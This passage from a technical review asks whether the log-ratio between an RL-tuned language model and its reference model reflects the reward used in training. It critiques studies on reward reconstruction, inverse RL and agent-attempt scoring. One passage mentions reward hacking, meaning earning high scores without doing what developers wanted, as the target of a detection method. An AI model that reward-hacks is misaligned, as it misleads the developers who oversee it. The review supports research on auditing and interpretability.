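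Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy earned more training reward at a given KL divergence, so it moved closer to the ideal curve. Its score from a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement, did not measurably improve, but only the training reward is relevant to this test. Rafailov and colleagues fitted a similar curve to DPO-style methods using win rates that GPT-4 judged, but a falling win rate may reflect a flawed reward rather than a policy that stopped short of its optimum.

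The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still describes PPO's KL divergence as much higher than that of best-of-n. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with a new algorithm on summarisation and dialogue, varying the penalty, and found that the two reached very similar reward at each KL divergence. Neither method was clearly more efficient, so both could be well below the ideal curve.

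Best-of-n is also usable only at modest distances. Gao and colleagues used n up to 60,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10. A divergence of 30 would require about 3 × 10¹³ samples per prompt.

### Responses that neither policy produces

Suppose the running example has a fourth response, D, with a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of one in a billion. Its reading at the optimum would be −0.297. But if updates to similar responses have raised D's probability to one in a million, its reading is 0.69, far above the 0.203 that A, the best response, has at the optimum.

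This error adds about 0.000001 to the shortfall in the objective. It affects KL(π*‖π) even less, because D would be even rarer under the optimum. It doesn't visibly change the reward earned per unit of KL, and D would appear about once in a million samples from the tuned policy. All the averages could therefore look perfect even if the log-ratio ranked D above every good answer.

The only way to find such an error is to get D from another source, score it with the training reward, and compare its reward minus reading with that of ordinary responses to the same prompt. People who use log-ratios to score text from other models or human writers often face this problem, because neither the tuned policy nor the optimum may write that kind of text. A small spread on the policy's own responses is weak evidence that the error on such text is small.

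## How closely does the log-ratio match the reward model used in training?

A direct test would take a policy trained by PPO or GRPO, compute its log-ratio on several responses to each prompt, and correlate the results with the scores from the reward model used to train it. This would take little compute, because each response needs only one pass through the policy, the reference model and the reward model. No published study that reports this correlation is easy to find, so the central measurement for this subject seems to be missing. The existing evidence is indirect and consists of one comparison of gradients and several attempts to reconstruct a known reward from a tuned model's text or internal activity.

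### A comparison of gradients

The study closest to a direct test is *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026). It scored each token with a GRPO policy's own log-ratio and computed how these scores would change the network's weights. It then used the cosine to compare the direction of that change with the direction given by Monte Carlo estimates of the reward, which average the reward over sampled completions. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

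The log-ratio showed little or no agreement with the reward model in five runs with a KL penalty, where the cosines were −0.05, 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.10. The test could have detected agreement, because estimates from the two halves of the Monte Carlo samples had an average cosine of 0.85 with each other, while random noise averaged 0.01. Without the penalty, the cosine at single checkpoints ranged from −0.77 to 0.77.

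Ideal early stopping would give a much closer match. In the running example, A, B and C have rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and B and C share a first token. After ideal updates up to t = 5, the same calculation on a table of logits gives a cosine of 0.99. The GRPO policies' log-ratios must therefore have contained much more than a scaled-down reward.

These cosines don't show how well the log-ratio ranks whole responses, because a weak signal in each token can add up over a long response while random noise partly cancels. Also, the log-ratio accumulates over the whole training run, but the Monte Carlo estimates it is compared with concern only the current policy. A network may have little left to learn where its log-ratio is largest.

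### Estimating the correlation from averages

Published averages can give a rough value for the missing correlation. For a small departure from the reference, the gain in average reward is about equal to the covariance between the log-ratio and the reward, and the KL divergence is about half the variance of the log-ratio. Combining the two gives

correlation ≈ (gain in average reward) / (σ √(2 KL)),

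where σ is the standard deviation of the reward among the reference's responses to the prompt. The formula is exact at any distance if the log-ratio and the reward are jointly normal under the reference. It can be well off otherwise. In the running example with β = 0.1, σ is 0.391, and the ideal run stopped at t = 5 gains 0.284 in average reward at a KL divergence of 0.376. The formula then gives 0.84, although the true correlation is 1.

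*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes an RLHF study in which the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. By the formula, this suggests that the correlation stayed about the same during training, but it doesn't show how high the correlation was. If σ is 1 and the KL divergence is 8, a perfect correlation would raise the reward by 4 and a correlation of 0.3 would raise it by only 1.2, but the line could be equally straight in both cases. Developers who publish curves of reward against KL could let readers calculate the correlation by also publishing σ.

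### Recovering the log-ratio from samples

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published agreement with known rewards, using a method that never computes the log-ratio. The method trains a separate network to tell a tuned model's responses from those of its starting model. For each prompt, the network scores one response from the tuned model and four from the starting model. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training raises the probability of the tuned model's response.

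Trained perfectly, this network would return the log-ratio. Suppose a set contains responses y₁ to y₅, and one of them came from the tuned policy. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was yᵢ is

[π(yᵢ|x)/π_ref(yᵢ|x)] / Σⱼ [π(yⱼ|x)/π_ref(yⱼ|x)].

The network's own probability is exp(sᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where s is its score. The two agree for every possible set only if the score equals the log-ratio plus a constant for the prompt. Beigi and colleagues prove this assuming that the tuned policy is an exponential tilt by the reward, but the result holds for any tuned policy because every policy is an exact tilt by its own implicit reward.

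A perfect score multiplied by β therefore equals the reading, including its error. The half-trained policy from the first section gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04, against 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35 under the reference. When a pair consists of A and B, with one response from each model, the tuned policy wrote B 56% of the time. A perfect network would therefore score B above A, although A has the higher reward, and training on more samples would make a network more likely to learn this wrong order.

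Beigi and colleagues want an objective that explains how the tuned model's behaviour changed, and they don't claim to recover the exact training reward. They want to use this objective to find and remove the features behind reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted). It may even help if the objective accurately reflects the tuned model's errors.

Their tests used Llama-2-7B tuned on five known reward models, with three random seeds for each.

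| Reward model | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation | Pairs in the same order | Overlap of the two top tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.89 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| RM-Ultra | 0.89 | 0.91 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

Spearman correlation compares rankings, and Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. (The introduction of *IR3* claims a correlation of at least 0.89 in every configuration, which isn't true of these figures.)

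Spearman correlation rises from 0.79 with 5,000 training pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, but doesn't improve further with 100,000. Enlarging the network from 98 to 210 million parameters doesn't help either. Beigi and colleagues take this to mean that the limit is the information in the models' behaviour rather than the network's capacity. If they are right, the network has more or less learned the log-ratio, and 0.89 is a fair estimate of the log-ratio's correlation with the reward model, which nobody has measured directly.

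Another explanation is that a small network learns broad features of text more easily than small shifts in the probabilities of particular tokens. It may therefore smooth away scattered noise in the log-ratio but keep systematic errors, such as a bias toward length. The log-ratio itself would then correlate less well with the reward than the network does. Beigi and colleagues had what they needed to compute the plain log-ratio for the same responses, but they report no score for it.

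They also don't say which responses they scored, which could matter a great deal. In one of their comparisons, the average reward was 2.15 for the starting model and 4.55 for the tuned one. Suppose the test set mixed equal numbers of responses from both, and rewards within each group had a standard deviation of 1. A score that recorded only which model wrote each response would then have a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the reward. Computing the correlation separately for each model's responses to each prompt would remove this effect.

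Another useful control would compare each reconstruction with the other four reward models. Most reward models give high scores to clear and relevant answers, so a reconstruction could agree with all five without reflecting the one used in training. Tuned policies do seem to differ depending on their reward model. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes in words what Llama-3.1-8B learned from GRPO on HH prompts with three different reward models. Only the policy trained with the DeBERTaV3 reward model tended to validate people's feelings. But verbal descriptions can't show how closely each policy follows its reward.

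### Training a new policy on the recovered reward

Beigi and colleagues also reran PPO from the starting model, using the reconstructed reward in place of the original. They compared the first tuned model with the new policy and with a model trained to imitate the first tuned model's responses.

| Policy | KL divergence to the tuned model | Average true reward | Win rate against the tuned model |
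|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Retrained on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Tuned model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

They describe the retrained policies as functionally indistinguishable from the originals, which is nearly right by average reward and win rate. Retraining recovered 94% of the gain in reward but removed only 48% of the KL divergence, and imitation recovered 68% of the gain but removed only 3% of the divergence. Two policies can therefore earn nearly the same reward and still have quite different log-ratios.

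The KL figures can't be divergences over whole responses. By Pinsker's inequality, two policies with a divergence of 0.0458 differ by at most 15 percentage points in the probability of any outcome, so the starting model would have had to win at least 35% of comparisons, but it won 18.2%. The figures may be averages per token, in which case the divergence between the retrained policy and the tuned model would be about 4.8 over a 200-token response. They may also contain misprints, because the appendix gives the divergence for the default settings as 0.021 in one table and 0.21 in another.

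It is unclear how much of the remaining divergence comes from errors in the recovered reward, because PPO also varies between runs. Training two policies on the original reward with different random seeds would measure that variation. If those two policies were also 0.024 apart, the recovered reward would be as good as the original for this purpose, and the divergence would come from differences between training runs.

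### Predicting the reward from activations

A network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, may also reveal what training rewarded. *Beyond Training Objectives* (2023) proposed fitting a linear function to the changes that RLHF makes inside a language model and comparing the result with the training reward. In the later version of that work, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tested the idea on a reward simple enough to check word by word.

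They used PPO with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.5 to train three small models to continue film reviews. The reward for a text was the sum of its words' ratings in VADER, divided by five and limited to between −10 and 10. VADER is a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive).

To recover the reward, Marks and colleagues took activations from the five layers that had changed most and converted them into sparse features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then replaced a word in a review with a positive, a neutral and a negative alternative, such as "great", "okay" and "awful". They estimated the positive word's reward as the distance between its activations and the neutral word's, and the negative word's reward as minus its distance from the neutral word. Finally, they trained a linear regression to predict these estimates from the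 features and compared its predictions with VADER's ratings.

| Model | Kendall correlation with VADER | Correct sign, positive words | Correct sign, negative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 76.4% | 84.2% |

Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The best result, 0.093, means that only about 55% of pairs were in the right order. The other two results were not statistically significant. A regression with random weights scored −0.037.

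The two kinds of result are hard to reconcile, because predictions that get most signs right should also put most pairs of a positive and a negative word in the right order. Marks and colleagues print a sample of eleven words for GPT-Neo-125m, and its Kendall correlation is about 0.56, far above the 0.023 they report overall. In this sample, all 30 pairs of a positive and a negative word are in the right order. Of the 25 pairs of words with the same sign, 11 are right, 10 are wrong and 4 are ties, which is no better than chance. The overall figure may come from a set of words less evenly split between positive and negative.

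Even the correct signs are weak evidence about the reward. Marks and colleagues supplied them by making the distance negative for every negative word, so the regression only had to distinguish positive from negative language, which a language model can usually do before RLHF. Repeating the procedure on the starting model would test for this, but the only baseline they report is the regression with random weights. Their accuracies of 99.8% and above are weak evidence for the same reason. They come from models trained with DPO, where the task was to sort text into positive and negative examples rather than to predict a reward model's scores.

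### Reconstructing a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied it to models they had trained with PPO to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward model. They trained Pythia-70M for 600 steps with an initial KL coefficient of 0.035, and Pythia-410M for 12,000 steps with 0.1.

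Joselowitz and colleagues reconstruct the reward by adding a single linear layer to a frozen language model. They train this layer to score non-toxic examples higher than toxic ones, with a larger penalty for pairs in the wrong order. In principle, the non-toxic examples come from the tuned model and the toxic ones from the model before tuning. In the runs they call good, the accuracy against human toxicity labels was 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one.

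These accuracies are probably weak evidence about the tuned policies. The good runs seem to have been trained on labelled sentences from a public dataset, which the researchers call "perfect demonstrations". Two results support this interpretation. PPO barely changed the larger model, whose chance of producing toxic text on a standard set of prompts fell only from 23.7% to 22.2%, yet its reconstruction was the more accurate one. That reconstruction also gave the right label on 14.6% of the test sentences where the training reward model was wrong, whereas a faithful copy would have repeated those mistakes.

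Agreement with the reward model was lower. The larger model's reconstruction classified 72.0% of test sentences as the reward model did. In one of the runs that the researchers call poor, the reconstruction labelled every sentence non-toxic and still agreed with the reward model on 64.2% of them, the share that the reward model labelled non-toxic. The 72.0% is better than this comparison suggests, because the larger model's reconstruction labelled most sentences toxic, and two unrelated classifiers with the same proportions of toxic and non-toxic labels would agree only about 47% of the time.

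The poor runs are more informative about unfinished training. In those runs, the demonstrations came from a tuned policy whose toxicity scores were almost the same as before tuning. The smaller model's reconstruction detected none of the toxic test sentences, and the larger model's detected 18.4%. When training has hardly changed a model's behaviour, its samples contain very little information about the reward.

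Suppose an ideal run on the running example stops with a tilt strength of only 0.1. The log-ratio of A is then 0.1 higher than that of C, and anyone with both models can compute this gap exactly. The gap is much harder to estimate from samples. Among pairs of A and C with one response from each model, the tuned policy wrote A 52.5% of the time, so measuring the gap with a typical error of 0.05 would take about 1,600 such pairs. Failing to reconstruct the reward from samples is therefore weak evidence that the log-ratio contains no information about it.

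Inferring a reward from the tuned model alone is riskier still, because its outputs reflect the starting model as well as the training. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, estimated how much weight models give to honesty and kindness from their answers to questions such as what to say about a friend's bad cake. Across eight PPO and DPO runs, the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data or the training method. The log-ratio removes the starting model's contribution by subtracting its log-probability.

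### Ranking is not the same as scale

Most of these results concern ranking, which is the easiest kind of agreement to achieve. Even a Pearson correlation of 1 would not measure the slope, which distinguishes an ideal run that stopped early from one that finished.

Contrastive training also measures large gaps poorly. If the tuned model's response scores 8 higher than each of the four others, the loss is only 0.0013. Raising the gap to 12 lowers the loss to 0.00002, so training barely corrects errors in gaps this large. Log-ratio gaps of this size are common over whole responses.

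The reconstructions from *Insights from the Inverse* have no meaningful scale, because their training only requires a wide enough margin. The average scores for non-toxic and toxic sentences were 11.1 and 1.1 for the smaller model, and 7.1 and −18.6 for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues found eight versions of the smaller model's reward that classified sentences about equally well but scored them quite differently. Rewording one harmless comment barely changed the reward model's score, from 5.21 to 5.28, but lowered the larger model's reconstructed score from 18.3 to 7.8.

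### Responses that the policy rarely produces

The log-ratio probably matches the reward model worst on text that the policy seldom produced during training. Marks and colleagues found some sign of this in Pythia-160m, where the predicted ratings were more accurate for words that the tuned model wrote more often. During PPO, the model is rewarded for a word only when it writes that word, so it may never have learned the ratings of words it rarely wrote.

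The *IR3* figures may show the same pattern. If scores and rewards were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, about 70% of the responses in the top tenth by score would also be in the top tenth by reward. Beigi and colleagues report around 91%, so the agreement was much closer among high-reward responses than elsewhere. PPO makes high-reward responses more common and therefore samples them most.

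A contrastive network is also never trained on responses that neither model writes. Its score for such text depends on how it generalises, which may differ from how the language model does. If training has accidentally made a very rare bad answer less rare, the log-ratio can rank it above good answers, as in the previous section's example. The network, with no examples of that answer, might correctly score it low. Its reconstruction would then match the reward better than the log-ratio does, and its high correlation with the reward would be a poor guide to that answer's log-ratio.

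## What do log-ratios between released checkpoints show?

Outsiders who compute a log-ratio from released checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) usually don't know the training reward, β or how long training ran, and often lack the true reference policy. They can still test whether the log-ratio is useful, for example for identifying successful attempts at a task. Oh and colleagues did this for agents from four model families. They call a token's log-ratio its "progress advantage" because it would equal the optimal advantage, up to the factor β, if the tuned policy had reached the KL-regularised optimum.

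### Choosing one attempt out of eight

In the first test, Gemma4-4B and Qwen3.5-9B made eight attempts at each task in four benchmarks. The benchmarks were 200 tool-calling tasks (BFCLv4), 100 purchases on a simulated shopping site (WebShop), 97 office, banking and travel tasks (AgentDojo), and 50 airline customer-service conversations (from τ²-bench). Each scoring method chose one attempt per task. The table shows how often the chosen attempt succeeded, averaged over the four benchmarks.

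| Way of choosing | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random (expected value) | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| WildReward-8B (trained reward model) | 33.1% | 54.8% |
| ThinkPRM-7B (trained reward model) | 30.9% | 52.2% |
| ThinkPRM-14B (trained reward model) | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Log-ratio | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The log-ratio closed about half the gap between a random and a perfect choice. Three scores based on the tuned model's own confidence did worse, with best averages of 31.4% and 55.8%.

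The trained reward models were not hard to beat, since they did little or no better than chance. WildReward was trained on chatbot conversations and ThinkPRM on mathematics, rather than on tasks like these. Oh and colleagues also trained a reward model on WebShop itself, following the published AgentPRM recipe. Choosing among attempts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that model picked a successful one on 33 of 100 tasks, compared with 35 each for the log-ratio and ThinkPRM-14B.

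Almost all of the log-ratio's advantage came from WebShop and the airline tasks. On AgentDojo, choosing by log-ratio succeeded less often than a single attempt in which the model always took its most likely next token (43.3% against 48.5% for Gemma4, and 91.8% against 94.8% for Qwen3.5). On BFCLv4, the two approaches tied.

### Predicting success and finding errors

The second test was whether the log-ratio could predict which attempts had succeeded. Four models attempted each of 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks once. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One comparison was with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger language model, which read each transcript and predicted the outcome.

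| Domain and model | Log-ratio | Claude judge | Best trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma4-4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.478 |
| Airline, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.655 |
| Airline, Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.314 |
| Airline, Olmo3-7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Retail, Gemma4-4B | 0.690 | 0.852 | 0.643 |
| Retail, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.678 | 0.899 | 0.610 |
| Retail, Qwen3-14B | 0.715 | 0.864 | 0.689 |
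| Retail, Olmo3-7B | 0.664 | 0.656 | 0.670 |

The log-ratio did best on three of the four airline comparisons, but the judge did much better on retail for every model except Olmo3. The airline figures are imprecise. Qwen3-14B solved only six of the 50 tasks, and the 95% interval for its log-ratio's AUROC is 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues don't claim that the improvement is statistically significant in general.

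This test compares attempts at different tasks, although each reading includes an unknown constant that depends on the prompt. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the constant can't rank a failure above a success, because an exponential tilt gives every success a positive log-ratio and every failure a negative one. With other rewards, a success on one task can have a lower log-ratio than a failure on another. In the airline domain, the average log-ratios of successful and failed attempts already differed in the first steps, so the difference may partly reflect how hard the tasks were.

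The third test used 184 failed attempts by teams of agents running on GPT-4o. Human annotators had marked the decisive error in each, and the predicted error was the step with the lowest log-ratio score. On the part of the benchmark that used a hand-crafted agent system, these predictions came close to matching those of AgenTracer, a model trained specifically to find such errors. This is encouraging because the log-ratio can be especially inaccurate on text that neither of its two models wrote, as was the case here. But a capable model can assign low probability to an error step for many reasons unrelated to its training reward.

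### The choice of scoring rule

A log-ratio gives one number per token, so scoring a whole attempt requires a rule for combining the numbers. Oh and colleagues tried 25 rules, each pairing a way of combining the numbers within a step with a way of combining the steps. Both tables report results from whichever rule worked best for each model and benchmark.

With so few tasks, choosing the best of 25 rules can produce a large gain by luck. Gemma4 solved 29 of the 50 airline tasks at least once in eight attempts, and picking one of the eight at random would succeed on 34.5% of all 50 tasks. If those 29 tasks were equally hard, the best of 25 independent random rules would reach about 45%. The log-ratio reached 48%. Luck probably contributed less than this calculation suggests, because the real rules give overlapping results and the tasks differ in difficulty. It could still explain a good part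 of the gain.

The log-ratio held up fairly well when Oh and colleagues used one fixed rule for each application. For choosing attempts, its average rank among eight methods slipped from 1.50 to 2.44, which was still the best. For predicting success, it slipped from 1.62 to 3.75, behind the Claude judge at 2.00 but ahead of the next method at 4.12. These figures are still somewhat flattering, because the researchers picked the fixed rules by their performance on the same benchmarks. (They also describe the rule for choosing attempts inconsistently. The text takes the mean over tokens and the maximum over steps, while the table's caption takes the last value both times.)

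Some of the rules also have little connection to the theory. For a whole response, the theory supports adding up the token log-ratios. The rule that best predicted airline success instead takes the tuned model's highest token log-probability at each step, subtracts the reference model's highest, and averages the differences over steps. The two highest values may belong to different tokens, so their difference may not be the log-ratio of any token.

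### What a wrong reference adds

A released pair usually spans several stages of training, often imitation of good answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The reference policy for the last stage is the model that entered it, but many developers release only the final model and the base model, which comes before all of these stages. Comparing those two gives

log(π/π_base) = log(π/π_ref) + log(π_ref/π_base).

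The first term on the right is the log-ratio the theory describes. The second contains every change from the earlier stages, such as learning to follow a chat format or write tool calls.

In the running example, the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. Suppose the base model gave them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and that earlier training made B more common only because the example answers were written in B's style. The table shows the log-ratio of the ideal run with β = 0.1 to the base model.

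| Response | Reward | Added by the wrong reference | Log-ratio to base at t = 5 | Log-ratio to base at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.69 | 0.42 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| C | 0 | −0.54 | −3.37 | −8.51 |

At the optimum, A still ranks above B. At t = 5, B ranks above A, although ideal early stopping alone would have preserved the correct order. The reward's contribution grows during training while the error from the wrong reference stays fixed, so the error is larger relative to the reward's contribution when training stops early.

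Three of the four main pairs that Oh and colleagues used had a base model as the reference. Only Olmo3 had a late-stage reference, the checkpoint after DPO. If the results depended on isolating the last stage of training, Olmo3 might be expected to stand out, but its log-ratio had the second-highest AUROC of the four on airline tasks and the lowest on retail tasks. This is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

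A wrong reference could also explain one of Oh and colleagues' examples, in which an agent correctly refused to cancel a reservation. Its tool calls had positive log-ratios, although their log-probabilities under the tuned model were low. The researchers take this as a sign that the log-ratio rewards progress toward the goal. But a base model has had little training in writing tool calls, so the log-ratio could be positive for any well-formed call, right or wrong.

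### A run with a known reference

To measure how much harm a wrong reference does, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct themselves with a form of PPO for 200 steps. They used two puzzle games, Sokoban and FrozenLake. Moves always have the intended effect in Sokoban, but only 80% of the time in FrozenLake. For each of 64 new starting positions, they sampled 128 attempts, selected the one with the highest average log-ratio, and checked whether it had succeeded.

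They compared three references. The true reference was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the base model used as a stand-in for it was Qwen2.5-3B, and the third was a model made by taking a weighted average of the base and final models' weights.

On Sokoban, the true reference led to a successful attempt for all 64 positions. The base stand-in was 4.1 percentage points better than choosing at random, and the merged reference recovered about 60% of the gap between those two references. On FrozenLake, all three references gave similar improvements over a random choice but fell well short of a perfect choice.

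The Sokoban result is the best evidence in this work that a log-ratio can reflect a known reward after a short, ordinary training run. But it tests only the highest-scoring of 128 attempts, so the log-ratio could rank the other 127 in almost any order, and it doesn't measure the scale of the reward. The FrozenLake shortfall fits the theory, since even an optimal policy's log-ratio doesn't reflect the reward gained from a lucky slip on the ice.

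Merging worked less reliably on a released pair of checkpoints. With Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks, simply averaging the weights mostly made predictions worse, while TIES, a merging method that handles conflicting weight changes, improved them for most mixing proportions between 0.2 and 0.7. Oh and colleagues conclude that the reference should be neither too close to the tuned policy nor too far from it.

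According to the theory, the right reference is the one that training used, whatever its distance. Merging uses only the two endpoints, so it cannot identify the intermediate checkpoint. If a network's logits changed in proportion to its weights, averaging would multiply every token's log-ratio by the same factor and add a normalising term for each context. Any improvement must therefore come from that term, from the network's departure from proportionality, or from the merged model happening to resemble the intermediate checkpoint.

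### Does a high log-ratio mark a good step?

A different experiment casts doubt on reading a single step's log-ratio as that step's advantage. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and compared its actions with those of the starting model in the same situations. For FrozenLake, they could calculate the exact value of each action, assuming perfect play afterwards.

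The tuned model's average action was better than the starting model's in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of situations in a programming benchmark. If the tuned policy were the starting policy reweighted toward more valuable actions, its average action would be better in every situation where the actions differed in value. The tuned model did better in about two-thirds of situations that followed a deliberately inserted mistake, which suggests that training mainly taught it to recover from errors.

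Training therefore seems to have moved probability toward worse actions in many ordinary situations. However, Zhu and colleagues sampled only 16 actions per model in each situation, so some comparisons are noisy. The theoretical advantage also assumes that the agent stays close to its reference afterwards, so it could rank actions differently from a value that assumes perfect play.

Zhu and colleagues also summed the log-ratio over whole attempts at command-line tasks. The total averaged about 228 for the tuned model's successful attempts and 26 for the starting model's. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, an exponential tilt in a predictable environment would give every success on a task a log-ratio of log(p/p₀), where p₀ and p are the success rates before and after training. A log-ratio of 228 would require a starting success rate below 10⁻⁹⁹. Almost all of the 228 must therefore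 come from something other than a reward for success, most likely small shifts in wording that add up over thousands of tokens.

### A useful log-ratio without a training reward

A log-ratio can be useful even when training involved no reward. In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained base models to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then used the log-ratio of each resulting model to its base as the reward for further training with PPO.

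This often worked well. On an instruction-following test, Llama3-8B scored 28.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 41.5% after PPO with the log-ratio as its reward. PPO with a public reward model trained on human preferences reached only 31.1%. Mistral-7B's average over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 to 32.4. However, Llama3-8B's score on graduate-level science questions with written reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%.

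Let L be the log-ratio of the supervised model to its base. If the KL penalty in this second stage is measured from the supervised model, the optimal policy for the reward L has a log-ratio to the base of (1 + 1/β)L, where β is the penalty coefficient. Zhang and colleagues used coefficients of 0.2 and 0.5, which give multipliers of 6 and 3. PPO therefore pushes the model further in the direction that supervised fine-tuning had already taken. That helps if the direction is a good one, even if there is no hidden reward.

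Their attempt to give this reward token by token failed. Nearly every token received a reward of zero or more, and the model wrote longer and longer answers, as one would expect, since the log-ratio tends to rise over text that the tuned model writes. Giving the whole sum at the end of the answer stopped the growth, although both versions give the same total for the same answer. The difference must therefore come from the training procedure, specifically how PPO estimated advantages from the rewards, and not from the reward's optimum.

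Some researchers would object that supervised fine-tuning does learn a reward. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive supervised fine-tuning as a special case of the implicit reward learning that DPO performs. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that the supervised fine-tuning objective is a special case of inverse Q-learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. They also recover a reward for each token and use these rewards to improve the model further.

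These results concern a reward that would explain the example answers, not one that somebody used to score responses. Such an explanation always exists, because any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The derivation by Wang and colleagues also relies on an identity that holds only for rewards within a fixed range, but log-ratios are unbounded. Even if their account is fully correct, the log-ratio of a supervised model reflects what the people who wrote the examples tended to write, including their habits of style.

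A log-ratio between a better and a worse model can therefore be a good score without containing a training reward. Two results from the agent experiments fit this explanation. Gemma4's log-ratio predicted the success of Qwen3.5's airline attempts slightly better than Qwen3.5's own log-ratio did (AUROC 0.754 versus 0.720), although the two models came from different companies and were trained differently. And when Oh and colleagues used the best combining rule for each score, the reference's log-probability alone averaged 0.695 over the eight airline and retail comparisons, compared with 0.732 for the log-ratio, so much of the information that predicted success was already in the reference.

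Oh and colleagues wanted a way to score agents without paying people to label every step. They could fairly argue that, for this purpose, a log-ratio that reflects general competence is as good as one that reflects the training reward. It may even be better, since a training reward can have flaws. They acknowledge that their theory assumes released models are close to the optimum. They call this assumption "barely falsifiable" because developers seldom publish full training details, and they ask for controlled experiments to check it.

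A developer choosing among an agent's attempts can ignore that assumption and test the log-ratio on a few hundred labelled tasks, with the combining rule fixed in advance. An auditor trying to learn what a company rewarded needs the assumption, because a log-ratio could pass that test while mostly reflecting earlier training stages, changes in style and general skill.

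## Can a reading be corrected for unfinished training?

A reading can be only partly corrected for unfinished training. Multiplying the log-ratio by a constant undoes ideal early stopping. Someone with saved checkpoints could also undo the errors of ordinary gradient steps, but only if they knew how each update worked. Regressing out length removes some of the reward along with the drift. The obvious check on a corrected reward is to train a new model on it, but this can succeed even when the reward is wrong.

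### Rescaling

In the running example with β = 0.1, the ideal run that stopped at t = 5 has a tilt strength of 3.93 instead of 10. Multiplying its log-ratios by 2.54 gives those of the optimum, up to the usual constant. This factor can be calculated from β and t, or from a single known reward gap. But multiplying by a positive factor can't change the order of responses, and it enlarges every other error along with the reward.

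Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, used rescaling to try different KL penalties without retraining. Raising π*/π_ref to the power m, multiplying by π_ref and renormalising gives the optimum for a penalty of β/m. Generating text from this policy would require a sum over all possible responses, so they apply the power one token at a time, adding m times the tuned model's logits to (1 − m) times the reference model's.

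The token-by-token version is only approximate. If B and C share a first token, applying it to the stopped run with m = 2.54 gives A a probability of 54%, compared with 38% at the optimum. Early stopping shrinks the log-ratios of different tokens by different proportions, so no single factor restores them all. Someone who only wants to score existing responses can avoid the problem by scaling each response's total log-ratio.

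In a test with a known reward, Liu and colleagues trained a small model with PPO to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. Rescaled models and models retrained with the corresponding penalty earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. With a learned reward for summaries of Reddit posts, the two kinds of model had similar win rates for rescaling factors from 0.5 to 10.

The retrained models went through the same kind of training, so they may share the errors of the original. Their agreement shows where a run with a weaker penalty would have gone, which may not be where the reward points. It also suggests that these runs weren't stopped very early. In an ideal run that stops at t = 5, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the tilt strength by a factor of only 1.24, not 10. (Win rates are a coarse measure, so this is weak evidence.)

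Large factors also damaged the text. At a factor of 10, the chat model Zephyr-7B ran words together. At a factor of 5, a version of PaLM 2 was supposed to rewrite arguments in natural prose, but it copied them verbatim and added stray characters.

### Direction and scale

Rescaling the log-ratios for a prompt by a common factor changes their scale but not their direction, meaning their sizes relative to one another. Rescaling can raise the average reward even if the direction is wrong. A small increase in the factor changes the average reward in proportion to the covariance between the log-ratio and the reward under the current policy, so the average reward rises whenever that covariance is positive.

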